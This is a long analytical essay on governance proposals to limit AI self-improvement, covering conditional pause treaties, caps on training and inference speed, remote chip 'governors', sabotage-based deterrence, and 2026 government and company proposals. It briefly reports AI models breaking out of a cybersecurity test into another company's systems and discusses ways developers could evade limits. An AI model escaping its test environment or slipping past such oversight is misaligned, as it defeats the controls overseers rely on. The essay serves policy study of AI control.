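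It is less clear who would decide. Scholefield and colleagues describe a network of institutes "with authority to pause development", but they make states responsible for enforcing a pause and give no voting rule for when institutes disagree. The most natural reading is that the American institute would make the finding and the American government would have to act on it.

The company would then have to stop developing that model, so it could not finish training it or, presumably, fine-tune it. The Observatory's 2024 version was broader and would have halted any potentially unsafe training in the signatory countries, including training by rivals about to reach the same point. Under either version, people could still develop narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery, and general models that the institutes considered safe enough.

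However, the provisions don't clearly forbid the company from running the unfinished model. It could stop the training, have 10,000 copies look for better methods, and use those methods to train a new model that stayed below the threshold. The institute would have no duty to test the new model, however capable it was. Pausing one model would therefore not stop the self-improvement loop unless the treaty also restricted the use of existing models for AI research.

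### Would governments that doubt the danger sign?

The best argument for a conditional treaty is that a government can sign it without believing in the danger. Under MIRI's draft, governments would give up a valuable technology now because of a disaster they may think impossible. Under the conditional treaty, a sceptical government that turned out to be right would have paid for some audits and inspections without having to stop anything. If it turned out to be wrong, it would already have inspectors and an agreed procedure.

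But governments would find this promise harder to keep than to make. The model that triggered the pause would probably be one of the most capable in the world, so the country developing it would have to stop just as it was pulling ahead. A government that had signed because it expected never to have to stop might then look for reasons to doubt the tests. It would be more willing to comply if it were sure its rival would have to stop at the same point, which again depends on trusting the rival's institute.

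The present American government objects to mandatory checks on AI models as well as to the idea that AI might escape control. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, creates a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It adds that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing new models. The treaty would require audits of every model above the threshold from the beginning. A government opposed to such requirements could refuse to sign even if it were certain that no model would ever trigger the pause.

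### Would the tests come too late?

MIRI objects to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that even an existing ability can go unnoticed until someone prompts the model differently, fine-tunes it or gives it better tools. A model may also seem more capable than it is because it recalls similar tasks from its training data.

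Scholefield and colleagues summarise an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti, who thinks that current tests provide better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a bioweapon, but one that can answer them may not be much help either. Righetti wants tests whose results would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether a model enables non-experts to make a bioweapon. But if AI systems were improving AI within weeks, a developer would have replaced the model before a trial lasting several months ended.

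A safety buffer would help, but it would also mean pausing models that weren't yet dangerous, and sceptical governments would sign the treaty mainly because they expected to avoid such pauses. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the public and policymakers may respond only to actual harm, so they want companies to report incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. President Trump responded in September to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, but he asked companies only for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, which is far weaker than a pause.

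### The American centre has little power or independence

The Observatory chose safety institutes as judges because they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the companies, though not necessarily of their governments. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate does not mention loss of control or automated research. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which could easily include a treaty that let other countries' institutes help pause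 an American model.

The centre can test leading models if their developers agree. In June it had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check.

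CAISSI is also small and unstable. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to the White House. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. But it would also let a president who didn't want to pause America's best model under the treaty put pressure on the people testing it.

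The government can act quickly without the centre. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to require a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure it complied. The order restricted access but did not stop Anthropic from training models. It still shows that an American government can make a leading developer switch off its best models almost at once, though a cabinet secretary, not a testing institute, made the decision.

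### Britain can test models but not stop them, and China has no single institute

The British AI Security Institute is closer to what the treaty needs because it researches loss of control and has a much larger budget. In a July 2026 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called its technical ability world-class but found that it relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and has little connection to regulators, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group wants a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release.

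In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that the institute thought might help users make weapons of mass destruction. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that AI should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That approach is poorly suited to automated research, because a company can use a model internally to improve AI without releasing it. In July, Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, but by August Britain had not announced mandatory testing before release, eWeek reports.

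China had no official national AI safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote their paper in March 2025. They cite research that found five Chinese organisations sharing the work: CAICT, TC260, the Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Shanghai lab and the Beijing academy also build AI models, so they might have to judge work similar to their own. Before China could carry out the treaty, it would have to choose which body makes the finding that triggers a halt and give that body enough authority to stop a Chinese company.

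## Keep the Future Human and Superintelligence Strategy: limits on running AI, and deterrence

A pause on training, such as the one in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, still lets a company run the models it already has, even as automated researchers. Two plans from March 2025 try to close that gap. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a legal limit on how fast anyone may run an AI system. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes deterrence instead of a speed limit. It expects rival states to sabotage any project that hands AI research over to AI, and aims to use that threat to deter such projects.

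### A runaway in stages

Aguirre thinks the self-improvement loop has already begun, and divides it into stages that mostly get faster. Success in AI attracts investment in better hardware, which takes years to produce results. People with AI assistance develop a new model in one to two years. AI systems generate training data over months and build their own software tools in days or weeks. Later, groups of AI systems might take hours to weeks to find better ways to work together. Finally, AI might improve itself without people, at a speed nobody can predict.

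Each stage has a different bottleneck. Developing a new model requires a long and complicated training run, but the only bottleneck Aguirre lists for groups of AI systems reorganising themselves is the rate of inference. A cap on training would therefore not slow that stage.

Speed also makes AI harder to control. Aguirre compares this to running a large company whose staff all work a hundred times faster than the boss. Even if the staff were perfectly loyal, the boss would soon be approving decisions without understanding them.

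### A cap on training and a cap on speed

Under Aguirre's plan, no AI output could result from more than 10^27 FLOP of computation, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments could adjust both starting values. The first limit was higher than the total computation used for any model trained by March 2025, and about 50 times the estimate for GPT-4. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Like the other drafters, Aguirre treats computation as a "very imperfect" but verifiable proxy for ability.

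Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s running a model, so the speed cap allows about 100,000 H100-equivalents running at top speed. If regulators counted only the operations performed, an operator whose chips achieved 40% utilisation could use 250,000.

How many automated researchers would fit within the cap depends on how much computation each one needs. Dividing 10^20 by Aguirre's estimates for matching human speed gives very different answers:

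| AI system | FLOP/s to match human speed | Copies within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B, an efficient later model | 3 × 10^14 | about 330,000 |
| Original GPT-4 | 3 × 10^15 | about 33,000 |
| OpenAI's o3 on hard puzzles | 10^20 | 1 |

The first two rows are for producing text at the speed of human thought. The third is for ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. OpenAI's o3 reasoned at such length that it probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP per puzzle. An AI that could do research well would probably need an amount of computation between these extremes, and less each year as models became more efficient. Even 3,000 copies, which could work around the clock, would outnumber the 2,708 contributors MIRI counted for six leading models.

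The speed cap would therefore limit automated research without preventing it. A company with a million H100s could not use all of them on a single research effort, but it might run ten separate systems, each within the limit, and have its staff carry results between them. Aguirre describes an AI system as connected neural networks and other software, so a regulator would have to decide whether ten groups of agents that share a code library are connected.

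### Counting the computation behind AI-made models

Aguirre's accounting rules may restrict self-improvement more than the caps do. The rules count every earlier computation that could have changed a model, so a fine-tuned model's total includes the original model's computation, and the total for a small model trained on a larger one's output includes the larger model's computation. The count stops only where a person has made a significant change to the input, and it excludes trial models that people rejected on their own judgement.

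Read literally, these rules also cover research. If an AI designs its successor, a different answer from the designer would have produced a different successor, so all the computation behind the designer counts toward the successor's total. If each generation adds 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the first three total 9 × 10^26 and the fourth would break the 10^27 cap. A group of agents that kept building on its own results at the maximum speed would reach the cap in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, not counting the computation used to train the agents.

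An ordinary training cap has no such brake, because its count restarts at zero for each new model. But a company could avoid the brake by having an engineer revise every design and then claiming that a person had changed it significantly. Regulators would have to define how much a person must contribute, which is the reverse of A Narrow Path's "major role" problem.

### Chips that need permission to run

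Aguirre wants the chips to enforce the caps. Many phones already install only approved software and lock if someone steals them. An AI chip could similarly need permission from a remote "governor", which by default would be the company that sold it. The governor would license a fixed amount of computation at a time, and could switch a model off by not renewing the licence. Chips could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster and so its speed.

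The governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within that time can be at most 150 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Smugglers cannot make a more distant chip reply in time, because no signal travels faster than light.

Under the plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a governor. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency that could lower the caps as algorithms improved. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the features needed for a first version. MIRI estimates that secure monitoring devices could take two to five years, which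 suggests that a determined government might defeat that version.

A governor also measures only how much a chip computes. Aguirre presents this as an advantage, since nobody outside the company would need access to its data or models. But the governor could only limit the amount of automated research, not distinguish it from running a customer service chatbot.

### Liability for autonomous, general and highly capable AI

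Aguirre accepts that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level AI "unless it is quite low". The plan therefore adds strict liability for AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A developer would pay for any harm such a system causes, even if the developer was careful. Everyone responsible for the system would share the liability, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct.

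Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system lacks one of the three properties, or that it is safe and controllable. They could also do so by staying well below the caps, at no more than 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. Later, regulators would have to approve a safety plan before anyone trained a system with all three properties.

Liability is poorly suited to automated research. A model that works only inside the company may harm nobody until it has helped build something much more dangerous, and by then a lawsuit could be useless. The developer might also argue that an AI trained only for machine-learning research is narrow. Aguirre acknowledges that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, and would let judges order a halt to dangerous training or inference. Such orders would be more useful here, if someone outside the company knew enough to go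 to court.

In a footnote, Aguirre says it would be wise to forbid AI that can "autonomously self-improve", but the plan's main provisions contain no such ban. Aguirre also endorses A Narrow Path, which does contain one, but expects it to need even more political will.

### Is the training cap too high?

The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's Strict Threshold, and could easily permit an AI that does research as well as people. Aguirre thought that o3, which was already within the cap, might have reached expert level in mathematics, programming and some sciences with the right tools. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and says a cap would not stay useful for long if the same were true of the most capable AI.

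Aguirre answers that the caps are meant to stop runaway superintelligence, while liability and licensing cover less capable systems. The agency could also lower the caps. But an automated researcher is the most likely route from those systems to superintelligence, and it would be looking for the improvements that make a cap obsolete. The objection defeats the 10^27 limit if that limit is the only safeguard. The speed cap and the rule that models inherit computation hold up better, because both would still restrict an automated researcher once it was built.

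### Why rivals would sabotage an intelligence recursion

Aguirre also writes that if a rival came close to rapidly self-improving AI, governments might begin by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories, and he expects this to end in catastrophic war. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts such attacks too, but argues that fear of them could keep every side from pushing AI development too far. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

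*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, defines this as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. A country that achieved it could greatly expand its research effort and leave its rivals behind. It might then develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and those rivals could not rely on its promise not to use them. Even its allies would have reason to worry, because people would supervise very little of the process and might lose control of the result.

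A state that feared this could start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Finally, it could widen hostilities to targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. MIRI's Protective Actions include some of the same attacks but would enforce a signed agreement, whereas MAIM could operate without one.

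MAIM relies on sabotaging a rival's project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The rival doesn't need to know who was responsible, because the prospect of losing the project is enough to deter it. They argue that such attacks are feasible because leading AI projects need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, the chip supply is fragile, and security at most AI companies is lax.

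### A red line in place of a cap

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a red line instead of a cap on FLOP, enforced by the threat of sabotage rather than by inspectors and courts. Hendrycks's example of the line, quoted in David Abecassis's MIRI essay *Refining MAIM*, is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Ordinary AI development, including research in which AI helps people, could continue below the line.

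*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments track AI chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and hostile states. It also proposes that the United States make more of its own chips. To keep deterrence stable, it suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States could also verify the location of chips and use AI to help inspect data centres.

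Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for dominance. They expect deterrence to hold off superintelligence only for some years, while states build something easier to verify. *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves open whether people should ever attempt a recursion, but says any attempt should happen only in a controlled setting and not in a race.

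### Could a rival see a recursion in time?

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence by sabotage works only if states can detect and respond to dangerous development faster than any country can break out. Abecassis thinks automated research is about the latest possible red line, because it might lead to a decisive advantage before a rival reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put superintelligence months to years after recursion, which would leave plenty of time to react.

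Even a few months' delay in stopping a rival's AI project could let its lead grow substantially. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States. Suppose an American project did a decade's work in a year, and China took two months to notice and stop it. The American project would have made 20 months of ordinary progress while China made two, so the gap would have grown from six months to two years. If the project did a decade's work in a month, a single week would add more than two years to its lead.

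It is also unclear what a rival would look for. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models. An agency could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and recommend an attack.

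Arnold adds that at least a dozen American companies are building leading models, often at several sites. Spying on them all would be difficult, and the spies might steal the methods they were monitoring, which would speed up their own country's project. A government close to a breakthrough would have a strong reason to spread false information suggesting it was far behind.

Both the MIRI essay and Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country approaches the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Anthropic's Claude came to write most of the company's merged code without any obvious moment when a foreign government could have said that research had become automated. If the last human decisions disappear just as gradually, other governments may be unable to tell when a country crosses the red line, even if the line is clear in theory.

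Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. But a vague threat that can deter an attack the victim is certain to notice, such as one on the grid, is much weaker against research that looks like normal business.

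Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary data centres, but that would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic that rivals would accept some transparency to avoid a worse confrontation.

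### Would sabotage stop the project?

Even a rival that noticed in time might only delay the project by sabotaging it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one from before the damage. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept building AI, but more slowly.

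Hendrycks and Khoja say delay has value. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money on defences, and might choose a less risky method than recursion. But stronger defences could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

A government might not believe that threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by protecting its projects and promising massive retaliation, the opposite of the restraint MAIM needs.

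Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals can detect these much more easily than research, and would have more time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier red lines might be necessary, and think inspections could support them. States would then have to agree on how many chips in one place are too many, which would bring back something like a compute cap. They would also have to convince each other that they would attack a data centre before anyone had used it for anything unusual, even though most governments still consider it legitimate to build one and would regard bombing it as an act of war.

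## Calls and company proposals of 2026 to limit AI self-improvement

The plans described so far came mostly from researchers and campaigners. In 2026, people who can sign a treaty or halt a large training run began to call for limits too. Heads of government did so at the United Nations in September, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published a series of proposals between June and December. These texts are much shorter than MIRI's draft and leave most of the details open.

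### What 22 leaders asked for at the United Nations

Aguirre (2026) writes in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, and that a UN-backed scientific panel warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Its 22 signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

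They declare that AI must remain under human control, and make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in all regions get access to expertise.
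- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The leaders do not mention self-improvement, name a compute level, or propose an enforcer. The new institution would resemble the Conditional AI Safety Treaty without the pause. When a model crossed a threshold, governments would meet and still have to agree on what to do. Testing before deployment would also miss models that companies use only in their own research.

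The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, although Aguirre reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, pressed for stronger controls that week. The signatories still have two sources of leverage that the call doesn't mention using. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and the European Commission helps to regulate a market that no large AI company would want to lose.

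On 9 November, Finland and other governments joined researchers and leading AI companies in a declaration in Paris. They pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Those pledges follow up on the September requests on testing and reporting.

### Civil society groups name self-improvement

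Three days after the leaders' call, three AI governance groups published a more specific one. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), written with CeSIA and The Future Society, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The groups argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improvement would widen the gap. A government could accept this argument without believing that AI might escape control, because the gap also makes it harder to deal with cyberattacks or the manipulation of children.

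The groups point out that companies already recognise the danger of self-improvement, but "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders can verify. A company would struggle to call a limit unreasonable after publishing it. But the companies' limits differ, and if governments required only what every company already accepts, they would end up with the laxest limit. The groups don't specify a compute level or define self-improvement.

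The groups do ask for an enforcer, an independent authority that would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, "including for internal deployment". This would close the gap in the leaders' call. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down. The groups want negotiations to begin immediately on thresholds and on an authority to verify them. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed, including the Existential Risk Observatory.

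The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, signed too and added its own demands. Aguirre, its president, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, called on every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also called on countries to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm, and exclude companies from their markets if they can't meet basic safety requirements. The ban on self-improvement was only a footnote in his 2025 plan but is now a main demand. The statement gives no compute level.

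National governments would enforce Aguirre's demands. Most of the September signatories have no leading AI company, so they have no training runs to forbid, but they could exclude companies from their markets. A company that expected self-improvement to put it far ahead could do without sales in one small country, but the threat of exclusion from the whole European Union would be harder to ignore.

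Four days later Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, responded to the leaders' call with a milder request in *We must pressure AI companies*. Brakel wants countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. Brakel also argues that governments should invest in hardware for verifying a future agreement that includes China and the United States, and that they must not shield AI companies from liability. Countries could begin applying pressure at once, but Brakel names no penalty for a company that refuses.

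In June, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti made a case, hosted by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, for a treaty on superintelligence itself. The September groups focus instead on AI self-improvement, which might lead to superintelligence. Governments that dismiss superintelligence as science fiction could find this demand easier to accept, because companies already report using AI to build AI.

### Two companies ask for regulation

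On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing AI later. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

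Anthropic had already said in its June report, *When AI builds itself*, that a slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the company's reasons for considering this harder than nuclear arms control: training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and a company that secretly continued might take the lead. Goldstein adds that Anthropic's analysis of how to manage the transition never mentions China, whose participation he considers essential.

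Anthropic promised to spend the following months bringing governments, researchers and rivals together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. Some critics saw the report as marketing. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. The offer did not require Anthropic to slow down until its rivals agreed to do the same.

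Both companies also asked for American laws that June, but they disagreed about who should make the final decision. OpenAI proposed that the government's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate every leading model before release and develop ways to measure self-improvement. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that there is no agreed way to measure self-improvement, so a duty to monitor it can't yet bind anyone. The companies would also help the centre develop the methods for judging them.

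Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed mandatory tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the tests to cover automated research and development as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Unlike the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, this proposal names automated research, but Khan's problem remains because a test needs a measure and a pass mark.

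By September Amodei thought testing was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. It proposes that companies give outside evaluators nearly the access that employees have, that democratic governments and industry together control the pace, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. That month Amodei and Sam Altman also briefed the UN Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

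### A waiting period before a model may help build the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, reproduces its main passages.

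Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to filter training data and make chips run calculations more efficiently, which he considers unremarkable. The other end is "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may soon be able to, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

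To keep companies away from that end, he would make them wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days and apply to any model with "significantly greater capabilities". A government agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait.

The rule limits how many times a year a new AI model can help build its successor. A 90-day wait allows about four such generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Goldstein puts the current interval between new models at about four months, so a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about a ninth. If AI systems shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. The limit therefore has more effect as self-improvement speeds up, whereas a compute cap has less.

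The wait has weaknesses too. The previous model, which may already be very good at research, can keep doing it throughout. Someone also has to decide when a model's abilities are "significantly greater". A company could improve its model in twenty small steps and claim that none of them was significant. Critics expect the same kind of salami slicing under deterrence. The wait also achieves little unless people use it to study the new model.

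Lifland and colleagues like the idea but want a longer wait. They estimate that a 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if companies kept to it throughout. White-collar automation is presumably delayed more because the waits add up over successive models. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it covers every small improvement, so they leave out the most obvious loophole.

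Amodei also wants the government to be able to block, under a defined procedure, the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. This goes well beyond OpenAI's June proposal, and it could stop automated research that never leads to a product. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects its judgements of risk to be contested, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

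The companies also differ on state laws. OpenAI's blueprint would replace them with federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should usually be free to go further, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. The last point meets Brakel's demand for no liability shield.

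### What Anthropic's six-week delay achieves

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest training run) without waiting for a law, moving it from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before training anything stronger. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

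The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its research. Its staff and models can spend the six weeks looking for better training methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The next model will arrive later than planned but may be better than the one Anthropic would have started training in November.

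Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks without a new model is a real commercial sacrifice, which weakens the charge that Anthropic only wants publicity, but such a sacrifice may barely slow progress toward automated research. The estimate doesn't count the main benefit Amodei wanted, which is to make the next model harder to steal and better behaved. It is unclear whether six weeks is enough for either, and forecasts of this kind depend heavily on how much the forecaster assumes research relies on large training runs.

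The forecasters disagree with Amodei more deeply about whether to pause. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland and colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

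Lifland's argument against a purely American slowdown is strong if making superintelligence safe takes many years, as he expects. American companies could use up their whole lead, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months, and still not have enough time. Amodei appears to think that good engineering and a modest slowdown could make the risk very small. Mowshowitz doubts this and adds that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to stay near the front, which encourages its rivals to go faster.

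### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by its perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. Their *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Laboratories would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

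The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. Averaging over a long text gives

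perplexity = 2^(average loss in bits per token).

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The losses are 1 and 3 bits, the average is 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone guessing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a "limit" on it means a lower bound, since even a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

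Prediction is also equivalent to compression. A program that uses this model's predictions could store 1,000 such tokens in about 2,000 bits, and a better model would need fewer. Pachocki argues that most of what people call AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on enormous amounts of data. He concludes that progress in compression is the best guide to progress in AI.

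*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which companies would adopt common limits based on this loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross the next limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. No outside body would have to approve.

The great advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that better training methods do not loosen it. Companies can also forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones, so they can stop before they cross the limit. A government would find a perplexity limit harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips from outside but need access to the model to measure its perplexity.

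Perplexity depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict the company's own code, so rivals can't repeat the measurement. A shared standard would need to use the same text for every model, and someone independent would have to keep that text out of the training data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. He agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he objects to using loss as the limit because loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

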